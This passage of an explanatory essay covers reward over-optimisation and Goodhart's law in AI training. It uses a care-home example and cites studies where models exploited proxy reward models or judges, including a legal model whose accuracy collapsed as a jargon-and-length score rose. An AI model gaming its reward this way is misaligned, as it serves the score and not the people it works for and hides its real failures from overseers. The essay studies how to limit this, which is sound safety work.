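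AI companies often penalise a model during training for drifting too far from its original behaviour. Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty can fail when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed. The model can behave as before nearly all the time and very occasionally produce an output that is mistakenly given a huge score. Its average reward can then be arbitrarily high while its measured drift stays close to zero.

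Kwa and colleagues also examined one small and one medium-sized reward model. The scores were broadly consistent with light tails, and when they searched for text with extreme scores, they found only small gains. This suggests that heavy tails weren't a serious problem for those models. They warn that future reward models could be different and that real errors are probably not independent of true utility.

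That second warning matters because the largest errors may occur in the worst outcomes. A care home that judges contentment by how calm residents look will slightly misjudge those on an outing and badly misjudge those under heavy sedation. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that if errors have the thickest tails where the goal is lowest, optimising the measure can drive the goal down without limit. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) describes a related case in which high errors tend to accompany low values of the goal, and making the tail of the error lighter causes the goal to fall faster. Light tails therefore don't guarantee safety when errors and outcomes are linked.

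Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can know in advance which of these situations a general-purpose AI system is in. To measure the tail of the error, someone would need the true goal in mathematical form, and then they wouldn't need a proxy. They conclude that harmful over-optimisation is a plausible default and that developers need a limit on how far they optimise.

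The argument from ignorance is sound for errors in situations nobody has examined, although people can judge many individual outcomes without a formula and so find some of the large errors. But not knowing the tail of the errors' distribution doesn't show that it is heavy. Kwa and colleagues point out that capping the score would prevent unlimited errors. A cap isn't enough by itself, though, because the railway machine chose the crash even though its values never went above 1.

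### The value fragility thesis

In 2009 Yudkowsky argued that human value is fragile, meaning that a future shaped by even slightly wrong values could lose almost everything worth having. According to a more general version of the thesis, if any two sets of values differ slightly, a future optimised very hard for one will be nearly worthless by the standards of the other.

Whether this thesis is true depends on what "slightly" means. If the two sets of values never differ by more than a small amount on any outcome, the thesis is false, because the 2ε bound limits the loss. If they differ on only a small share of outcomes, Cross and colleagues' theorems show that the loss can be total. Leaving out a whole good is a different kind of error, and Neth's example shows that the damage then depends on how much of that good people had to begin with. To establish the thesis for real machines, someone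 would have to show that training leaves large errors on a few outcomes and that the machine's search would reach those outcomes.

Suppose a system wants residents to be free but has a slightly wrong idea of freedom. It might count a door as open if a resident could unlock it with a code they have forgotten. On an ordinary day, this system and a good carer would make nearly the same choices. Their choices would diverge only if the system searched through unusual arrangements for the one with the highest score. The amount of optimisation therefore matters more here than in the usual example of a machine that turns the world into paperclips. That example doesn't help much with slightly wrong objectives, because a love of paperclips is very different from human values.

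Some values are also much less fragile than others. A system designed to give every resident at least one outing a month can achieve this completely and leave most of the budget for other things, whereas a system designed to maximize outings will always have a use for more money. A system that gives some weight to what residents want has a reason not to ignore goods its designer forgot. Someone who cares mainly about preventing suffering may not mind a future full of paperclips, as long as nothing in it suffers.

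The thesis is separate from whether people would agree after long reflection. Two families might start with different views about the care home and come to share the same values, and a small error in those values could still be disastrous under strong optimisation. Or they might never agree, yet each could live happily with the other's ideal home.

Dividing control between several imperfect systems may help if they leave out different goods. Suppose two systems each control half of Neth's budget of 20, and one maximises happiness while the other maximises beauty. Each spends 10 on its own good, which produces 3.32 of each, the best possible result, even though neither system has the right objective. If people also valued freedom and both systems left it out, freedom would still fall to its minimum.

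## Deciding how much to specify and how hard to optimise

The harm from an imperfect objective depends on both the errors in the objective and how hard the system optimises it. A designer can therefore reduce this harm by putting more information about the good into the objective or by making the system optimise it less hard.

### A lower limit on information

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, work out the least information that could make an objective safe. They imagine a designer who fixes a score for every outcome in advance, and an extremely capable system that then learns how the world works and maximises the score. An outcome is a complete record of what happens, and its true reward lies between −1 and 1. Under certain conditions, the score can be safe only if

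information ≥ (1 / attainability) × D(threshold, baseline).

The terms mean:

- Information: the number of bits that the score contains about the true reward. A designer who sends the system a message of fixed length about what people value needs at least this many bits.
- Threshold: the lowest expected true reward that counts as safe. It can't be higher than what people would get from a system that knows nothing about the world or their values. An untrained robot, for example, falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless.
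- Baseline: the expected true reward if the system maximised the best score that someone could choose knowing nothing about the world or people's values, plus half the standard deviation of that reward. Marklund and colleagues expect it to be near zero, because a very capable system with an arbitrary goal would rearrange the world in ways nobody wants.
- Attainability: the probability that a system which understands its surroundings could bring about one particular outcome if it tried, averaged over the surroundings it might face. The formula uses the most attainable outcome.
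- D: the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far apart two probabilities are. For v and b it is v log₂(v/b) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − b)).

With a threshold of 0.5 and a baseline of 0.01, D is 0.5 × log₂ 50 + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.99), or about 2.33 bits. If the most attainable outcome has an attainability of one in a million, the score needs at least 2.33 million bits.

| Threshold | Baseline | Attainability | Least information |
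|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01 | One in a thousand | 2,330 bits |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | One in a million | 2.33 million bits |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | One in a billion | 2.33 billion bits |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | One in a million | 3.98 million bits |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | One in a million | 0.21 million bits |

Attainability matters most because the designer has to prepare for circumstances that may never arise. Suppose the weather, staffing and residents' health can combine in a million equally likely ways, each making a different set of years possible, and that one year in 100 is acceptable. A score with no information about value would lead the system to an acceptable year 1 per cent of the time. Raising that to 50 per cent takes at least 2.33 bits for each combination, and the designer has to cover them all because any of them could occur.

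A file of 2.33 million bits is only about 290 kilobytes, smaller than most phone photographs. Getting that information from people is harder, because the answer to a two-option question carries at most one bit. A carer who answered one question every ten seconds would need about 6,500 hours, or more than three years of full-time work. If attainability were one in a billion, the same job would take more than three thousand years.

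Marklund and colleagues think the real requirement is far larger. Their example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. A full record of its prompts, data and logs might take terabytes, and the designer might have to list millions or billions of safe outcomes in case the first ones turn out to be impossible.

This seems to overstate the requirement, because the formula requires only enough bits to pick out some safe outcome, which can be far fewer than it takes to describe that outcome in full. If one outcome in a billion billion is safe, picking one out takes about 60 bits. It would take a terabyte only if safe outcomes were as rare as one in 2 to the power of eight trillion. They may be that rare among arbitrary strings of data, most of which are noise, but someone would have to show that they are that rare among the outcomes a real system chooses between.

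### Whether one outcome is evidence about another

The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent. Knowing that one year with the garden open was excellent would then not help us predict the value of an otherwise identical year with one more cup of tea. Nobody's values are like that, and if they were, we couldn't learn them from examples.

Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second version of the theorem, in which outcomes fall into known groups. Every outcome in a group has the same reward, but the rewards of different groups are still independent. The formula stays the same, except that attainability is now the chance of reaching any outcome in the group.

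If the system has a 50% chance of reaching some year in the most attainable group, the minimum information falls from 2.33 million bits to 2.33/0.5, or about 4.7 bits.

They doubt that generalisation will help this much in practice. In a predictable world, if the outcomes in a group are always either all attainable or all unattainable, the group is exactly as hard to reach as any one of its members. But outcomes can be similar in value without being attainable in the same circumstances. A year with a wet July can be as good as one with a dry July, though the weather allows only one of them. A system that can produce a good year in either case is more likely to reach the group than to reach either particular year. The theorem is therefore a serious warning about values that barely generalise from one set of circumstances to another, but we can infer little from it about how many bits human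 values need.

The limit also applies only to objectives that score outcomes. It doesn't apply to a system trained to copy a good carer's actions, but such a system would also copy the carer's mistakes.

### Goldilocks' law

Marklund and colleagues also prove a more encouraging result, which they call Goldilocks' law. Their system now starts from a base policy, which picks at random among the best policies that someone with no information could choose. A number λ (lambda) sets the optimisation pressure. At λ = 0 the system follows the base policy, and as λ grows it moves towards whatever scores highest.

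The law states that a score can contain arbitrarily little information and still make the system do better than the base policy at some positive λ. The only condition is that the policies in the base have some chance of differing in true value.

The proof uses a score equal to the true reward multiplied by a small number η, plus random noise. The noise is as likely to raise the score of a bad policy as a good one, so its effects cancel on average. As λ rises from zero, the expected true reward initially rises at a rate of η times the variance in true reward among the base policies. For example, if half the base policies have a true reward of 0.4 and half have 0.6, the variance is 0.01. With η = 0.1, the rate is only 0.001 per unit of λ.

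A very crude score can help, though perhaps not by much. The law doesn't cover every crude score, because its proof requires errors that are unrelated to true value. It also gives no method for finding the right λ.

### Three afternoons

An appendix to *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) has a small example in which moderate optimisation helps and strong optimisation does harm. Gans describes three possible outputs of a language model, but the same numbers could also describe three ways to spend an afternoon in the care home. The score is 60 per cent true quality and 40 per cent something irrelevant, which in the care home could be how quiet the building is.

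| Afternoon | Base probability | True quality | Quietness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garden | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Television | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Everyone in bed | 0.02 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

This score looks good at first. Under the base probabilities, its correlation with true quality is 0.88, and it is seriously wrong about only one kind of afternoon, which rarely happens.

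The system follows the Boltzmann rule, except that each afternoon's weight is its base probability times e^(λ × score). If we subtract the garden's score of 0.62 from each score, the weights at λ = 30 are 0.49 for the garden, 0.49 × e^(−4.2) = 0.007 for television and 0.02 × e^0.6 = 0.036 for bed. The probabilities are then 92, 1 and 7 per cent.

| λ | Garden | Television | Bed | Average score | Average true quality |
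|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.552 | 0.74 |
| 30 | 92% | 1% | 7% | 0.619 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 77% | 0% | 23% | 0.625 | 0.78 |
| 300 | 6% | 0% | 94% | 0.639 | 0.43 |

Moderate pressure replaces television with the garden, because the gap between their scores is large. Bed scores only 0.02 higher than the garden and starts out rare, so it takes much more pressure for bed to replace the garden. True quality peaks near λ = 30, and beyond about λ = 121 the residents would be better off with no optimisation. The average score keeps rising throughout. Between λ = 30 and λ = 300 it gains 0.02 while true quality halves, so owners who watched only the score would see slow, steady progress.

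### Over-optimisation in experiments

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this pattern in language models in 2022. They couldn't ask people about every answer, so they treated a fixed "gold" reward model as the truth and trained proxy reward models on its judgements. As they optimised against a proxy, the gold score first rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence from the original model and then fell.

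They varied the amount of preference data but found no clear rule for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their mathematical model, the true rewards of possible answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. Someone makes M comparisons, and a fraction p of all possible answers is relevant to any new question. The improvement over the base policy is then at most

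σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM)),

where K is the allowed KL divergence from the base policy, measured with natural logarithms.

Suppose the home collects 300 comparisons and p is 0.1. The second term is ln 61, or about 4.1, so the improvement can't exceed 2.9σ. Allowing K to go above 4.1 doesn't raise this ceiling, and it lets the system exploit errors more. Choosing the best of N candidates corresponds to K = ln N − (N − 1)/N, so the home should consider at most about 165 candidate plans. With 30,000 comparisons, the ceiling rises only to 4.2σ.

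Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction about data using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then had each one choose the best of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in the best gold score, compared with 80.3 per cent for the square root of M. Log M did nearly as well, at 99.0 per cent, and slightly better when the comparisons were noisy. The experiment is good evidence that extra comparisons bring sharply diminishing returns, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. It also tested only selection among existing answers, not training a model to produce new ones.

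In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained models to write stories. They trained a "gold" judge on 21,000 pairs of stories that Reddit users had voted on, then used its labels for other pairs to train smaller judges. For each prompt, the writing model produced two stories, a small judge picked one, and training made the model more likely to write that kind of story. Every ten training steps, the gold judge rated the results on the Elo scale used in chess.

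When the judge and the writing model each had 4 billion parameters, the writing model's rating peaked at 803 and fell to 501 by step 460. On the usual Elo scale, the gold judge would prefer stories from the peak to those from step 460 about 85 per cent of the time. By that step, a model trained with a judge that had never learned from the gold labels had a higher rating, 542.

That judge wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict. With judges of this kind, larger writing models peaked earlier in training. The two smallest models peaked near the end, while the 4-billion-parameter model peaked around step 320 and the 8-billion-parameter model around step 130. More capable models may find a judge's weaknesses faster, but the experiment didn't test this explanation.

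The most accurate judge on ordinary stories wasn't always the best one to train with. Judges that wrote out their reasoning agreed with the gold judge more often than verdict-only judges did, but the verdict-only judges produced higher peaks in seven of eight matched settings. In a separate test, a judge with 79.2 per cent accuracy trained a better writer than a later version of the same judge with 82.3 per cent. Accuracy on existing stories doesn't measure how a judge handles the unusual stories that training later produces.

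All these results depend on the gold judge, which is another imperfect proxy. In one setting, it gave high ratings to a model that began 94 per cent of its stories with the same line. When Raychev and colleagues asked a different AI judge to compare 80 pairs of stories from the two kinds of training, it preferred the verdict-only side 42 times, which is close to chance. The fall from 803 to 501 shows growing disagreement between two AI judges, and human readers' ratings might have peaked at a different point.

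In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a score that counted only citations, legal jargon and length. The score rose steadily, while accuracy on 320 yes-or-no legal questions fell from 50 to 7.2 per cent. Almost all of the fall came from missing answers, as the share of responses with a properly formatted answer dropped from 90 to 10.9 per cent.

The model may have learned to avoid committing to an answer, or it may simply have run out of room. Responses were limited to 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), the answer came last, and the score rewarded text longer than the limit allowed. In either case, the score did not depend on whether the response contained an answer. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the general problem as compression, in which an evaluator gives the same score to many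 different kinds of behaviour and training favours whichever is easiest to produce.

### Staying close to a base policy

A system that maximises λ times its average score, minus its KL divergence from the base policy, produces the weighting in the three-afternoons example. AI companies subtract this divergence during training to penalise drift, which is known as regularisation. They also stop training early, which limits how well a model can learn to exploit the score.

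The strength of the penalty is hard to choose. Sahoo and Shenk's penalty didn't prevent the collapse. Raychev and colleagues found the opposite problem with a verdict-only judge. Cutting the penalty to a fiftieth of its original strength raised the peak gold rating from 357 to 1,122, so the stronger penalty had greatly reduced quality with no visible benefit.

A designer can set λ by having people assess a sample of results at each level, since the score doesn't show where results start to get worse. In the care home, carefully assessing 100 afternoons each at λ = 30 and λ = 100 would usually be enough to notice the drop from 0.86 to 0.78. Like any random test, this would probably miss a very rare disaster.

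### Quantilisers

Jessica Taylor proposed quantilisers in 2016 as an alternative to systems that maximise. A quantiliser ranks actions by score and picks at random from the top fraction q of what the base policy would do.

With q at one half in the three-afternoons example, the top half consists of all the afternoons in bed, which are 2 per cent of the total, and garden afternoons, which are another 48 per cent. The quantiliser therefore chooses bed 4 per cent of the time and the garden 96 per cent, for an average quality of 0.88. With q at 10 per cent, bed's share rises to 20 per cent and average quality falls to 0.80. With q at 2 per cent or below, the quantiliser always chooses bed.

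This method is appealing because it limits expected harm whatever is wrong with the score. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as under the base policy, so expected harm can't rise by more than that factor. If the home's staff cause a serious accident once in 10,000 afternoons, a quantiliser with q set to one half causes one at most once in 5,000.

The drawback is that a quantiliser rarely does anything the base policy wouldn't do, so it is unlikely to discover a much better way of running a home. The guarantee also weakens over a series of choices. If the system quantilises 20 decisions separately with q at one half, a harmful sequence can become 2²⁰, or about a million, times as likely as under the base policy. Quantilising whole plans avoids this but requires a base distribution over them.

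### Optimising against a set of plausible proxies

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) assumes that the designer knows roughly how well a proxy correlates with the true reward under some reference policy, such as current practice. Many reward functions fit that correlation, and the paper's method looks for the policy with the highest worst-case reward across them.

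In the three-afternoons example, suppose the designer knows the average true quality, its standard deviation and its correlation of 0.88 with the score. Exactly two sets of true qualities fit:

- garden 0.9, television 0.6 and bed 0.4
- garden 0.85, television 0.61 and bed 1.43.

The evidence so far doesn't distinguish the sets, because hardly anyone has spent an afternoon in bed. Gans's quality is a probability, so it can't be 1.43, but the method doesn't use that information. The policy with the best guarantee chooses the garden about 96 per cent of the time and bed about 4 per cent, which gives an average quality of 0.88 whichever set is true.

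For larger problems, Liu and colleagues derive a formula for the guarantee. Let P be the policy's average proxy reward, rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy. Let χ² measure how far the new policy's behaviour departs from the reference. If the correlation is r, the improvement in true reward, in standard deviations, is at least

r × P − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − P²).

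The first term is the improvement the proxy predicts, and the second is a deduction for unfamiliar behaviour. As the correlation weakens, the first term shrinks and the deduction counts for more.

The method had better worst-case results than an earlier one that penalises distance from a reference policy, in tests on simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy, blood-glucose management and tomato watering, and on training a language model. This is expected, since the method optimises worst-case performance, but it also stayed competitive on the true reward.

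The designer still has to supply the correlation. Liu and colleagues tried several values in each setting and kept the one with the best worst-case result. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose, and they acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose one yet. The method can also be far too cautious. If the home has never tried evening walks, the correlation places no limit on how bad they might be, so a method that plans for the worst case will never try them.

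One remedy is to consider only rewards that are weighted sums of known features, such as health and contentment. This excludes absurd rewards, but its advantage shrank in tests where the true reward included a feature the designers had left out.

| Method | Average quality in the three-afternoons example | What the designer must supply | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 0.74 | A base policy | No improvement |
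| Full maximisation | 0.40 | A score | Any large error can decide the result |
| Staying close to the base | 0.86 at λ = 30, 0.43 at λ = 300 | A base policy and λ | The right λ is hard to find |
| Quantiliser | 0.88 with q at 50%, 0.80 at 10% | A base policy and q | Few new ideas |
| Robust optimisation | 0.88 | A reference policy and a correlation | Excessive caution about anything new |
| Asking a person first | 0.90, less the cost of asking | Someone who can judge | Interruptions and mistaken answers |

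### Asking during the task

Marklund and colleagues' limit applies to a score that the designer fixes in advance. They suggest updating the score during the task, for instance by letting the system ask about outcomes it is unsure of. In the simple case with a million combinations of circumstances, this could reduce the minimum information needed from 2.33 million bits to 2.33 bits. Once the system has data on the weather, the staffing and the residents' health, it needs information only about the years that are still possible.

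A system has to represent its own uncertainty to determine when to ask. Suppose it assigns equal probability to the two sets of true qualities that fit the evidence. The expected quality of an afternoon in bed is then (0.4 + 1.43)/2, or about 0.92, compared with 0.88 for the garden. A system that maximised expected quality without asking would therefore choose bed for everyone, so representing uncertainty doesn't automatically make a system cautious.

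If the system can ask a carer whether an afternoon in bed is really that good, it will choose bed if the carer says yes and the garden if the carer says no. The expected quality is then (0.9 + 1.43)/2, or about 1.17. Asking raises expected quality by 0.25, so the system should ask if the interruption lowers quality by less than that.

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues formalised a similar idea in 2016 as a game between a person who knows the reward function and a machine that doesn't. Both try to maximise that function, so the machine has a reason to treat the person's choices and corrections as evidence about it. An order to stop, for example, suggests that the machine has misjudged something.

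This works only if the system's list of possible objectives includes one close to the truth. A system that is certain quietness is good will have no reason to ask about it, and may attribute a carer's objection to tiredness. The answers can also be wrong, especially if the system describes the options.

Asking also takes people's time. If the system makes 1,000 decisions a day and asks about 1 per cent of them, staff can manage the ten questions. At 20 per cent they would have 200 and would probably start approving everything. The system should therefore save its questions for choices where the plausible objectives favour different actions and a mistake would be hard to undo. For example, it needs to ask about a sedative beforehand, but it can wait to ask about breakfast until it has got it wrong once.
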